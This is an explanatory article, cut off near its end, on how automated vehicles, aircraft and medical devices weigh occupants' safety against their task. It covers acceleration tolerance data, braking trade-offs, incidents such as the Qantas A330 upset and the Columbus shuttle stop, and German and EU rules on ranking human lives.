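# Automated systems that carry people: putting the occupants' safety before the system's task

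## What the conflict is and where it arises

Some automated systems carry the person they must protect or attach to that person's body. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars, insulin pumps and military aircraft. The person aboard or wearing the device is the occupant. Each system also has a task objective, which is what it is meant to achieve apart from keeping people safe, such as arriving on time, winning an engagement or holding blood glucose near a target. The task and the occupant's safety are usually compatible, since a car generally has to avoid crashing to arrive. In some situations they conflict, and engineers have to decide in advance what the system will do.

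Modern fighters can turn harder than their pilots' bodies can stand. The US Air Force physiologist Thomas Massa writes in *AGSM or G-LOC* that the F-22 and F-35 can easily do this, and that a pilot who blacks out in a hard turn may fly into the ground.

In February 2020, a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop from about seven miles an hour, and a passenger fell from her seat. The manufacturer, EasyMile, said the shuttle stopped "as it is programmed to do for safety" (Insurance Journal, 2020).

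An automatic insulin pump lowers high glucose, but the closer it keeps the wearer's glucose to normal, the less room remains before glucose falls too low. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the US, lists seizure, coma and death among the possible results of too much insulin.

On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia received false sensor readings and pitched the nose down to correct a danger that did not exist. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

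### Four forms of conflict

It is tempting to file all of this under "safety versus performance". That label hides the fact that the cases need different remedies.

In a fighter, the occupant's body limits how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre. Pilots measure the strain as load factor, the acceleration the occupant feels in multiples of gravity, or g. In a hard turn, the force runs from head to toe and drains blood from the brain, which can make the pilot lose consciousness. TBICoE (2025), a US military centre for brain injury, cites estimates that this has happened to between 9 and 20 per cent of military pilots. Air forces use tilted seats, pressurised breathing and suits whose air bladders squeeze the legs and abdomen, and they train pilots to tense their muscles and take short breaths. Each of these has measurably raised pilots' tolerance, Massa reports, but together they have not eliminated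 the problem. The limit also changes during a flight. Most incidents happen late in the sortie, when the aircraft performs better and the pilot is tired.

The conflict in that case arises without any malfunction, because the airframe and the person inside it have different limits. A pilot flying by hand has a reason to stay within the human limit, since blacking out also means losing the fight. An automated controller can keep turning after the pilot blacks out, so its designers have to build in the human limit deliberately.

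Sometimes protecting the occupants only interrupts the task. A protective function is a part of the system whose only job is to prevent harm to people, and it can limit or override the part that pursues the task. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) relates a rider's account of a Waymo robotaxi in Miami that reached the edge of its permitted area in March 2026, braked abruptly and sat across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck took it away. The rider was unharmed but did not reach their destination. Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters similarly breaks off an attack when it takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. This is probably the form of the conflict most people have in mind when they say that safety should come first, and in principle it is the easiest to settle, because arriving late is better than dying.

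The conflict is harder to resolve when the protective act itself hurts the occupant. The city's transport programme, Smart Columbus (2020), concluded after its review that a slight deviation in the shuttle's steering had triggered the stop in Columbus. EasyMile still called the stop "the safest response" in a statement printed by Smart Cities Dive (2020). That might be true for anyone standing in front of the shuttle, but the claim is much weaker for the woman sitting in it. Engineers call such an event a nuisance activation if the protective function worked as designed and no action was needed. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* relays reports of whiplash, sprains and back pain in other automated vehicles, many of them from hard braking or quick changes of direction.

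The Qantas accident was an erroneous activation, in which a protective function acts because of a fault or wrong data. Here the wrong data was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and stops holding the aircraft up, and the right response is to lower the nose. The A330 had three independent units measuring the angle, and the flight computers normally averaged the first two. If one of those two strayed far from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single false spike but failed when one unit produced repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, as happened on the Qantas flight.

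The resulting command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts undone. According to the ATSB, this was the only time the weakness had led to a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

People also come to harm when protection fails to act (a missed activation), so switching it off would not solve this. In a recall of Beta Bionics pump software, the FDA (2026) describes a glucose sensor problem that could leave the pump delivering background insulin without its usual automatic cut-offs for low glucose. The wearer then risks the severe low glucose that the cut-offs are meant to prevent.

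Finally, protecting the occupant can endanger people outside. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo vehicle onto US 101 in San Francisco, though it was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, though neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The pickup crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

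Hard braking creates the same exposure on ordinary streets. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA found that vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user, the regulator's term for people such as cyclists and pedestrians. Zoox conceded in its recall that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard", and changed the software.

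Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos over seven months and blamed most of them on other drivers. Where Waymo did seem to be at fault, the mistake was almost always too much caution. But Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. If that is roughly right, cautious stops do harm people outside the car, but much less than the cars prevent overall.

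### Hazard, severity and probability

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm. For an insulin pump, one hazard is an unneeded dose, and the FDA has recorded a software defect in Tandem Diabetes Care pumps that could cause one. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. Risk combines the two, so a frequent bruise and a very rare death may both deserve attention.

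Aviation regulators set a tolerable probability for each class of severity. The Australian investigators classed the A330's design weakness as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", because it was very unlikely to have caused anything worse than it did. One occurrence in 28 million hours fell within the limit for that class. So an accident that injured 119 people was within the range the certification rules allow, as some accidents will be under any rule that tolerates a probability above zero.

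Which of the four conflicts count also depends on how safety is defined. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under this standard, a hazard must come from a malfunction, meaning a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. A shuttle that brakes as its programmers intended has not malfunctioned, so its braking is not a hazard under ISO 26262. A later standard, ISO 21448, also covers systems that work as built but have inadequate specifications or sensors. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, is broader still. It covers the total risk from the whole vehicle, including damage to property and the environment as well as injury.

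Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think that even this leaves gaps. Their opening example is a robotaxi that cannot handle a situation safely, so it stops and blocks an ambulance or a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these cases injured anyone, but the delays still put people at risk, and a definition of safety based on crashes will tend to miss such delays.

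### Controllers, monitors and trained policies

The controller is the part of the system that takes in sensor readings and issues commands, such as steer left, lower the nose or deliver half a unit of insulin. A monitor is a separate and usually much simpler part that watches the controller or its surroundings and steps in when something crosses a limit. It often sends the system to a safe state, the condition a system moves to when it can no longer carry on. For driverless cars, regulators call this the minimal risk condition, and it generally means standing still somewhere out of the way. An airliner in cruise can't quickly reach a comparable state. After the first pitch-down, the Qantas crew needed about fifty minutes to get the aircraft onto a runway.

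Controllers come in two broad kinds, and the difference matters a lot for checking them. Some follow written rules. The A330's rule for angle-of-attack data was to take the average and, if a value strayed, hold the old one for 1.2 seconds. After the accident, engineers could read that rule, find the flaw in it and write a better one. A readable rule can still be flawed, though. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed this flaw when Airbus developed the system in the early 1990s.

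A trained policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error. It is typically a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns sensor readings into commands, and training adjusts those numbers until the commands are good enough. The network contains no explicit instruction such as "hold for 1.2 seconds", so an engineer who finds a bad response generally cannot fix it by replacing a single faulty instruction. The engineer can retrain the network, but this may also change its responses to other situations.

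Some policies learn by imitating recordings of human drivers or pilots. Others come from reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The designers write a reward, a rule that gives the policy a score at each step. The training program runs the policy many thousands of times and shifts its numbers towards whatever raised the total score. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes

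J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

as large as possible. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

That formula includes the occupant's safety only if the designers add it. Suppose they reward an automated fighter jet for getting behind its opponent and include nothing about the pilot. Training will then push the system towards the tightest turn the airframe allows. Adding a penalty for harming the pilot helps, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the formula can outweigh a penalty of fixed size.

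### What absolute priority could mean

Absolute priority for human life is a natural demand to make of such machines, but taken literally it would keep a driverless car in the depot forever. Any reduction in risk to people, however small, would outrank any gain to the task, however large, and every car journey carries some risk.

Even stopping does not always remove the risk. An insulin pump that stops delivering leaves its wearer heading for diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Two years earlier in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi moved when it should have stayed still. It struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her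 about 20 feet. A rule of "when in doubt, don't move" would have prevented the dragging but would not have helped the teenager.

In a system that still has to do its task, absolute priority for safety could mean a limit that the controller may not exceed, however much the task would gain. It could also mean that safety comes first only when the danger exceeds some threshold, and that other aims decide below it. The phrase "unreasonable risk" in ISO 26262 suggests a threshold, and under that standard society's moral concepts determine what counts as unreasonable. Someone still has to set the threshold and decide whose life has priority, since the people in the pickup truck on US 101 had as much claim to protection as anyone in a robotaxi.

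Designers first measure what the people aboard can stand. They then decide whose lives come first and how much risk to accept, and write that ranking into the planning software. They separate the protective function from the task, decide who may overrule it, set the point at which it takes over, and choose a safe state for a trip that cannot continue. Automatic insulin pumps combine all of these decisions in one small device. The manufacturer then has to convince a regulator, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Testers have to check that the system still puts the occupants' safety before the task under pressure. If the system uses a trained policy, designers have to revisit much of this work, because they must teach the policy that priority during training, impose limits on it while it runs, or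 both.

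## Finding the limits of the people aboard

Whether an acceleration is safe depends on its size, its direction, how long it lasts and how quickly it builds up, which engineers call jerk. A fighter pilot can stay awake through 9 g for two or three seconds, while a person standing in a bus without holding on may have to take a step at 0.1 g.

The limit also depends on what the designers want to prevent. Passengers complain about a ride at forces well below those that would injure them, and a standing passenger can fall and break a hip at accelerations that a belted one would barely notice. Fainting takes several seconds of steady force, whereas a hard landing can crack a vertebra in a fraction of a second.

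### Turning a body into a number

NASA's *Acceleration*, a summary of the agency's limits for spacecraft crews, shows that people's tolerance of acceleration depends heavily on its direction. People can tolerate 4 g through the chest for at least an hour. Under the same load from head to foot, they lose their sight in about five seconds, then their hearing and consciousness if it continues. NASA therefore sets separate limits for each direction, for seated and standing crew, and for accelerations longer and shorter than half a second.

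For the short shocks, NASA uses the Brinkley model, which treats the body as a single weight on a damped spring. If the seat accelerates at a(t), the compression x of the spring follows

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = a(t)

where ω is the natural frequency of the spring and ζ measures the damping. The quantity ω²x, in multiples of g, is the dynamic response, DR. Engineers work it out for each direction, divide it by a limit L for that direction, and combine the results into one score:

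β = √[(DRx/Lx)² + (DRy/Ly)² + (DRz/Lz)²]

NASA requires β to stay at or below 1, with limits that correspond to roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of injury. The model does not predict which part of the body would be injured or how badly.

The number in the specification already reflects a decision about how much harm is acceptable. NASA accepts a chance of minor injury of up to 4 per cent in most landings and other violent phases of flight, and up to 23 per cent in the roughest twentieth of them. It also sets a higher limit for sudden rotation of the head in an emergency than in normal conditions, because it accepts more risk then, not because the head can withstand more. For a man of average size, the normal limit corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of brain injury and the emergency limit to a 19 per cent risk.

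Some limits can be calculated from other limits. To get a maximum jerk for lunar rovers, NASA took the difference between the highest permitted accelerations in opposite directions and divided it by the shortest time in which the change could happen, 0.2 seconds for forward and sideways motion. NASA borrowed the method from a standard for amusement rides.

All of these numbers also apply to a particular seat and harness, and changing either can invalidate the model. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the crew's seat belt reels failed and their bodies flailed. Their helmets did not fit closely to their heads, and NASA lists the resulting head injuries as lethal.

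### Fighter pilots

In a hard turn, a pilot's brain can work for a few seconds without enough blood before the pilot passes out. Whinnery and Forster (2013), in *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, measured the time to loss of consciousness in 888 episodes in US military centrifuges between 1978 and 1992. When the load rose by 1 g per second or more, people passed out after 9.1 seconds on average, however fast it rose. Nobody passed out in under five seconds. When the load rose by less than 0.2 g per second, the average was 74 seconds, largely because the load took so long to reach a dangerous level.

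In the slow runs, people passed out at 7.3 g on average. The study puts the minimum threshold two standard deviations lower, at 4.7 g, but some people passed out below it. Eight of the episodes in the fast runs happened between 2.5 and 4 g.

For a designer, five seconds is a more useful figure than nine, because a limit set at the average would let roughly half of these people faint first. Even five seconds assumes that the pilot starts close to normal gravity, as in the centrifuge runs, whereas a pilot in a fight may go straight from one hard turn into another. And since Whinnery and Forster looked only at runs that ended in unconsciousness, a designer can't use their data to work out what share of pilots would faint at, say, 7 g. A safety filter, which trims an automated controller's commands to keep them within limits, can enforce a g-limit in flight, but someone has to choose the limit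 from data like these.

Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014), in *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, timed the recovery in 760 of the episodes. People stayed unconscious for 10.4 seconds on average and 38 at most. They came round after 8.3 seconds when the load came off at 1 g per second or faster, and after 13.6 seconds when it came off at less than half that rate. They took longer to return to purposeful action, which NASA puts at 24 seconds on average. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers six kilometres in that time. An automated fighter that detects an unconscious pilot should therefore ease its turn promptly, though easing it faster than about 1 g per second seems to gain little.

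### Passengers on their feet

In *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport*, Krašna, Keller and colleagues (2021) stood 24 healthy volunteers on a platform that moved like a bus pulling away or braking. The volunteers had nothing to hold and wore a harness on ropes, which caught them once they had travelled about 1.3 metres.

When volunteers stood like passengers facing the front of the bus, braking that built up slowly to 1 m/s², about 0.1 g, made 96 per cent of them take at least one step. In tests that imitated a bus pulling away, the harness caught about a fifth of the volunteers at 1.5 m/s². At 3 m/s², with the same jerk, it caught 75 per cent of those facing forwards and 88 per cent of those facing backwards. Doubling the jerk at 1.5 m/s² made forward-facing volunteers step sooner, after 0.41 seconds instead of 0.54, but the harness caught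 about as many people as before. On this evidence, limiting jerk alone would not keep people upright.

Krašna and colleagues say their results fit the limits of 1.0 to 1.8 m/s² that earlier researchers recommended for public transport. *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males* cites a recommendation of less than 2 m/s² for people using handrails and 1 m/s² for people without them. The same figures should apply in a tram or a train, since they describe the passenger's balance, not the vehicle.

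Ordinary buses routinely exceed these limits. They normally brake at 1.2 to 3.0 m/s², and *Injury Risk Predictions in Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Extravehicular Activities (EVAs)* cites a finding that at least half of passengers consider 2 m/s² or more unacceptable. Falls are still rare, at an estimated 0.3 to 0.5 per million passenger-kilometres, presumably because most people sit down or hold on.

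### The Columbus shuttle

The passenger who fell in Columbus was sitting down, but the shuttle had no seat belts. In a sudden stop, an unbelted rider has only friction and their own legs to hold them in the seat.

The service had started earlier in February 2020 with two EasyMile shuttles on a 2.9-mile route, each with a human operator who could take over the controls. The shuttle was travelling at 7.1 miles an hour when the steering deviation triggered the stop. At that speed, a vehicle braking at 3 m/s² stops in 1.7 metres and one braking at 8 m/s² stops in 0.6 metres, so a gentle stop would have taken about one metre more. Even if the steering really had been failing, the extra distance would have mattered only if someone had been standing within that metre.

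NHTSA then suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The shuttles could still drive empty on public roads. EasyMile called this "a clear indication it considers them safe for other road users". That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the shuttles were safe for their passengers.

The previous July, an abrupt stop by an EasyMile shuttle in Utah had already injured a 76-year-old man. EasyMile said that shuttle, too, had stopped as programmed, in that case for an obstacle. Afterwards the Utah shuttle ran at a lower top speed, with signs warning riders of sudden stops.

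In May 2020 Smart Columbus announced support for NHTSA's plan to return the shuttles to service with seat belts and more instructions for passengers. It was also working on adjustments to the shuttles that it said would reduce but not eliminate sudden stops. Of these changes, the belts probably helped riders the most, because a belted person can withstand much harder braking than an unbelted one.

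### Injuries to test drivers

Belts do not solve the problem completely, judging by injuries to people who test robotaxis. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) reports that TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025, based on injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) reports 16 among Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox.

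One of those contractors, Transdev, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked once for an unexplained reason.

Hard braking in a car, which reaches about 0.8 g, can cause these injuries even though NASA's tables list 2 g through the chest as tolerable for at least 24 hours. The NASA figure applies to a steady push into the back of a seat. Braking throws the driver forward, often without warning, against a belt that holds the chest and leaves the head free. A test driver may also be looking over a shoulder or reaching for the wheel at that moment.

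The count comes without the hours driven, so nobody can turn it into a rate or compare it with other driving jobs. It also covers only workers, so a paying rider with the same sprained neck would not appear in it.

Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. SlashGear reports that the hard braking happens at almost any speed when the system wrongly detects something. Designers have to choose both how readily a car brakes for a doubtful detection and how hard it brakes.

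### What gentleness costs

The simplest way to spare the people inside would be to cap the braking. A car travelling at speed v and braking steadily at a rate a stops in a distance

d = v² / 2a

A car braking from 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) stops in 32 metres at 3 m/s² and in 12 metres at 8 m/s², which is roughly the hardest it can brake on a dry road. Braking gently for the rider's comfort therefore endangers anyone standing in the extra 20 metres. If a pedestrian is just over 12 metres away when braking begins, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in time, but one braking at 3 m/s² hits them at about 40 km/h.

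| Braking limit | Effect on the people inside | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Speed after 12 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | Most people standing without a handrail must step | 96 m | 47 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | About the recommended limit for people using handrails | 48 m | 43 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | Most people standing without a handrail fall | 32 m | 40 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | Belted people are usually unhurt | 12 m | 0 km/h |

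Capping jerk also lengthens the stopping distance. Suppose a designer allows the full 8 m/s² of braking but lets it build up at no more than 5.6 m/s³, the lower of the two jerk values in Krašna and colleagues' tests of a bus pulling away. The brakes then take 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car needs 21 metres to stop instead of 12.

A single limit is therefore a poor choice for a road vehicle. A car can follow NASA's practice, with a gentle limit for routine driving and a much higher one for emergencies. That works well when the car detects a child in the road with certainty. If the estimated probability is only 20 per cent, the designers have to weigh a probable sprain inside the car against a possible death outside it.

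### Casualties in uncrewed aircraft

Armed forces want to evacuate wounded soldiers by drone, partly because medical crews have become targets. A NATO research group addressed patient safety on these flights in a 2012 report, *Safe Ride Standards for Casualty Evacuation Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Drone evacuation has now reached field trials.

During the Sabre Strike exercise in Poland in 2026, an uncrewed Flowcopter FC-100 carried a full-weight dummy in evacuation drills, DroneXL (2026) reports. US Army crews flew conventional evacuations alongside it so commanders could compare response time, access and risk. In May, Ukrainian forces tested a heavy drone with a person playing the casualty, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Begin Testing Drone-Based Air Evacuation* (2026).

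On 12 June, the iMEDCAP consortium demonstrated a full chain of search, ground transport, treatment and flight at a NATO exercise in Estonia. It describes the event in *Autonomous Medical Evacuation Demonstration* (Drones, 2026). The patient travels in a box with sensors and a robotic arm that can give injections, tighten a tourniquet or release air trapped in the chest. A remote doctor must authorise anything invasive. The aircraft lifts up to 175 kilograms and has a range of 50 kilometres, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026).

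These trials show that the aircraft can lift and carry a person. They are much weaker evidence of how the flight would affect a wounded person, because dummies and healthy volunteers have no wounds that could bleed or fractures that could shift.

The forces on a patient lying flat also come from different directions than those on a seated pilot. The aircraft's climbs and bumps act through the chest, the direction in which people tolerate force best. But if the patient lies head first, speeding up drives blood towards the feet, which could harm someone who has lost a lot of blood, and braking drives it towards the head, which could harm someone with a head injury. If the robotic arm is to work in flight, the ride also has to be smooth enough for it to use a needle.

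Speeding up and slowing down gently adds very little time to a flight. An aircraft cruising at 30 metres a second takes about 28 minutes to fly 50 kilometres, and changing speed at 1 m/s² instead of 3 adds 20 seconds. Keeping the flight gentle would be harder in gusts, or if the aircraft had to dodge enemy drones.

### People missing from the data

NASA acknowledges that the volunteers behind the Brinkley model were mostly young men in the military. The centrifuge subjects had all passed military medical examinations or the equivalent. Krašna and colleagues' volunteers were 34 on average, and a doctor checked that none had a health problem. Such screening excludes many disabled people, and neither the centrifuge studies nor the platform tests include figures for pregnancy.

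Differences between occupants matter less in a fighter, whose pilots have passed much the same examinations, than in a bus or robotaxi, which anyone can board. People over 65, and women in particular, are over-represented among those who fall when a bus pulls away, often before they have reached a seat. Older people also tend to need several steps to recover their balance, while younger people need one. A limit that keeps healthy 34-year-olds on their feet is therefore probably too high for many of the people who depend on buses most.

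NASA adjusts its limits to the people aboard. It lowers them for crew weakened by weeks of weightlessness, and scales its head-rotation limits to body size. But NASA knows exactly who is in the capsule, and a robotaxi company usually doesn't know who is in the car. The company could set its braking limit for the frailest likely rider, but then the car would need more room for every stop, including an emergency stop for a child in the road. Belts, handrails and waiting until everyone has sat down protect the same riders without lengthening the stopping distance.

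## Deciding whose lives come first and at what risk

The designers of a driverless car have to decide how much risk to its rider they will accept to avoid hitting a child in the road. European lawmakers have limited that choice by ranking human life above everything else and partly settling how the people inside the car rank against the people outside.

### How the law ranks human life

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical rules for automated driving, among them lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) requires a car that cannot avoid an accident to damage property or hurt an animal if that spares a person from injury. The members recognized that following this rule could cause wider harm, for example if a car hit a road tanker and its oil spilled. They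 adopted it anyway because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

Germany then wrote much of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021. The Library of Congress (2021) lists an accident-avoidance system among the equipment the Act requires, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) translates the provision in full. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another (life, health, property and so on), it must consider how important each one is, with human life ranked highest. If it has to choose between human lives, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics. The Ethics Commission gave age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics.

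The Act gives top priority to life but not to health. The commission's rule covered any injury to a person, whereas section 1e leaves designers to decide how to weigh, for example, a rider's sprained neck against a wrecked shopfront.

Kirchmair's translation also loses a distinction in the German text of the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). In the bill, the ranking of life applies when harm (*Schädigung*) is unavoidable, while the ban on personal characteristics applies as soon as lives are in danger (*Gefährdung*). A car can rarely predict who will die, and almost all its decisions involve danger rather than certain harm, so on a literal reading the ban would apply far more often than the ranking.

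The matching EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles. The duty to give human life the highest priority is among the requirements for ordinary driving, so it covers speed and following distance as well as crashes. The requirements for emergencies include both a ban on weighing personal characteristics and a provision that the car should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. A car can easily follow both when it gives more room to a cyclist than to a van, but they are harder to reconcile if it recognises a frail pedestrian, because frailty is both a vulnerability and a personal characteristic.

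EU and German rules also limit how sharply a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted people may accelerate or brake. The limit in normal driving is 2.4 m/s², slightly above the 2 m/s² that researchers have recommended for passengers holding a handrail. The EU adds a jerk limit of 5 m/s³. Both sets of rules let a vehicle exceed these limits when the danger to people requires it, so a shuttle may brake hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor if that avoids killing a pedestrian.

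*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these priorities unchanged and added rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users who cross their path. Avoiding all such collisions is a realistic requirement in a car park, where a slow car can nearly always stop in time, but it would be much harder to meet on an ordinary road.

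### People inside against people outside

Section 1e does not rank riders against pedestrians. The German transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) addressed their relative priority a year later in a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A driverless car must give the highest priority to the safety of its occupants, other road users and uninvolved bystanders alike. If it can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not put those people's protection second. The EU regulation contains the same ban.

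The ban is one-sided, since neither text forbids a car to rank its own occupants below other people. But the German decree limits what the car must do to protect others. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody, including its occupants. The Ethics Commission imagined a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children and can avoid hitting them only by going over a cliff. Under the decree, that car must brake as hard as it can but has no duty to go over the cliff. It is unclear whether its designers may program it to do so anyway.

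Kirchmair traces the ban to a remark by a Mercedes representative. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, told *Car and Driver* that an automated Mercedes should save the people inside it, because they were the ones it could most reliably save. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, backed away from the remark and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. The provision in the decree is still known as the "Mercedes rule".

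Von Hugo's reasoning was better than the headlines suggested, because a car can locate its rider exactly but may badly mispredict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. But this is an argument for using unbiased probability estimates, which can favour either the rider or the pedestrian. The rider has a belt and airbags and will usually survive a crash that would kill someone on foot, so a designer who counts both lives equally will often choose the crash that hurts the rider.

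There are at least three ways to make the choice. The car can protect its rider first. It can treat everyone alike, for example by keeping the largest risk to any one person as small as possible. Or it can minimise the total number of deaths to expect. Suppose it can either brake in its lane or steer into a wall, with these invented chances of death:

| | Brake in lane | Steer into wall | Rider first | Smallest risk to any one person | Fewest expected deaths |
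|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian ahead | Rider 1%, pedestrian 20% | Rider 10%, pedestrian 0% | Brake | Steer | Steer |
| Three pedestrians ahead | Rider 1%, each pedestrian 4% | Rider 10%, pedestrians 0% | Brake | Brake | Steer |

German and EU law rule out putting the rider first but do not specify which of the other two approaches to follow. Kirchmair points out that the German Act neither forbids offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save as many people as possible.

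The Ethics Commission could not agree on this either. Its members thought programming a car to reduce the number of casualties might be justifiable if it lowered every road user's risk equally. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and they left open what it should do when several people are already in danger and it can't save them all.

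The condition about equal risk is hard to meet, because someone who always walks and someone who always rides will not gain equally from any rule that decides between walkers and riders. The commission added that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which would seem to put a bystander on the pavement ahead of a robotaxi passenger. This rule helps less with cyclists or other drivers, who are also taking part in traffic. Parliament left it out of the Act. The commission also held that nobody, not even a car's user, should have a duty to die for others.

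Much of the German reluctance to decide by counting lives comes from a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not shoot one down to save people on the ground, because that would treat the innocent passengers merely as instruments. Kirchmair considers the judgment a poor guide to traffic. Shooting down an airliner is a deliberate and almost certain killing, whereas a swerving car usually only changes people's risk of harm. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights gives a prominent place to minimising harm, potentially even when that means weighing some lives against others. That seems right for a swerve that raises the rider's risk from 1 per cent to 10, but less convincing for a swerve off a cliff.

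### What people would accept

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys that put such choices to 1,928 people in the United States. In one, 76 per cent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many people the sacrifice would save. In another survey, it averaged only 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian.

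Respondents were less keen to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 when they imagined it sacrificing them and a family member, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. The researchers warned that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off safer cars.

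That warning applies more to private cars than to robotaxis, because robotaxi passengers do not choose the software and may never learn how it ranks their safety. The surveys also described deaths as certain, but a death is almost never certain when a car has to act.

Many ethicists think these dilemmas are a distraction. Noah Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), argued that designers should attend to how cars distribute risk in ordinary driving. This happens on nearly every trip. For example, when a car overtakes a cyclist as a lorry approaches, its position in the lane determines how much room each gets, and any extra space for the cyclist reduces the gap to the lorry.

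Kirchmair grants that cars will not constantly meet such dilemmas, but argues that even extraordinary situations will occur over millions of kilometres. He adds that designers must in any case decide what probability of collision is acceptable for a manoeuvre. The two positions are close, because lane position raises the same question as the cliff, with much smaller risks. A car that always keeps 20 centimetres too close to the cyclist puts its rider first without ever facing a dilemma. The bans on subordinating outsiders may not cover this behaviour, since the German ban applies to collisions and the EU ban sits among the rules for emergencies.

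### Absolute priority under risk

Philosophers call the strictest reading of "highest priority" lexical priority, and engineers call it a lexicographic order. It works like a dictionary, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A lower aim counts only between options that are equal on every higher aim. If option A carries a probability of death p(A) and achieves v(A) for the task, the car prefers A to B when

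p(A) < p(B), or p(A) = p(B) and v(A) > v(B)

Two estimates of p are almost never exactly equal, so v almost never counts.

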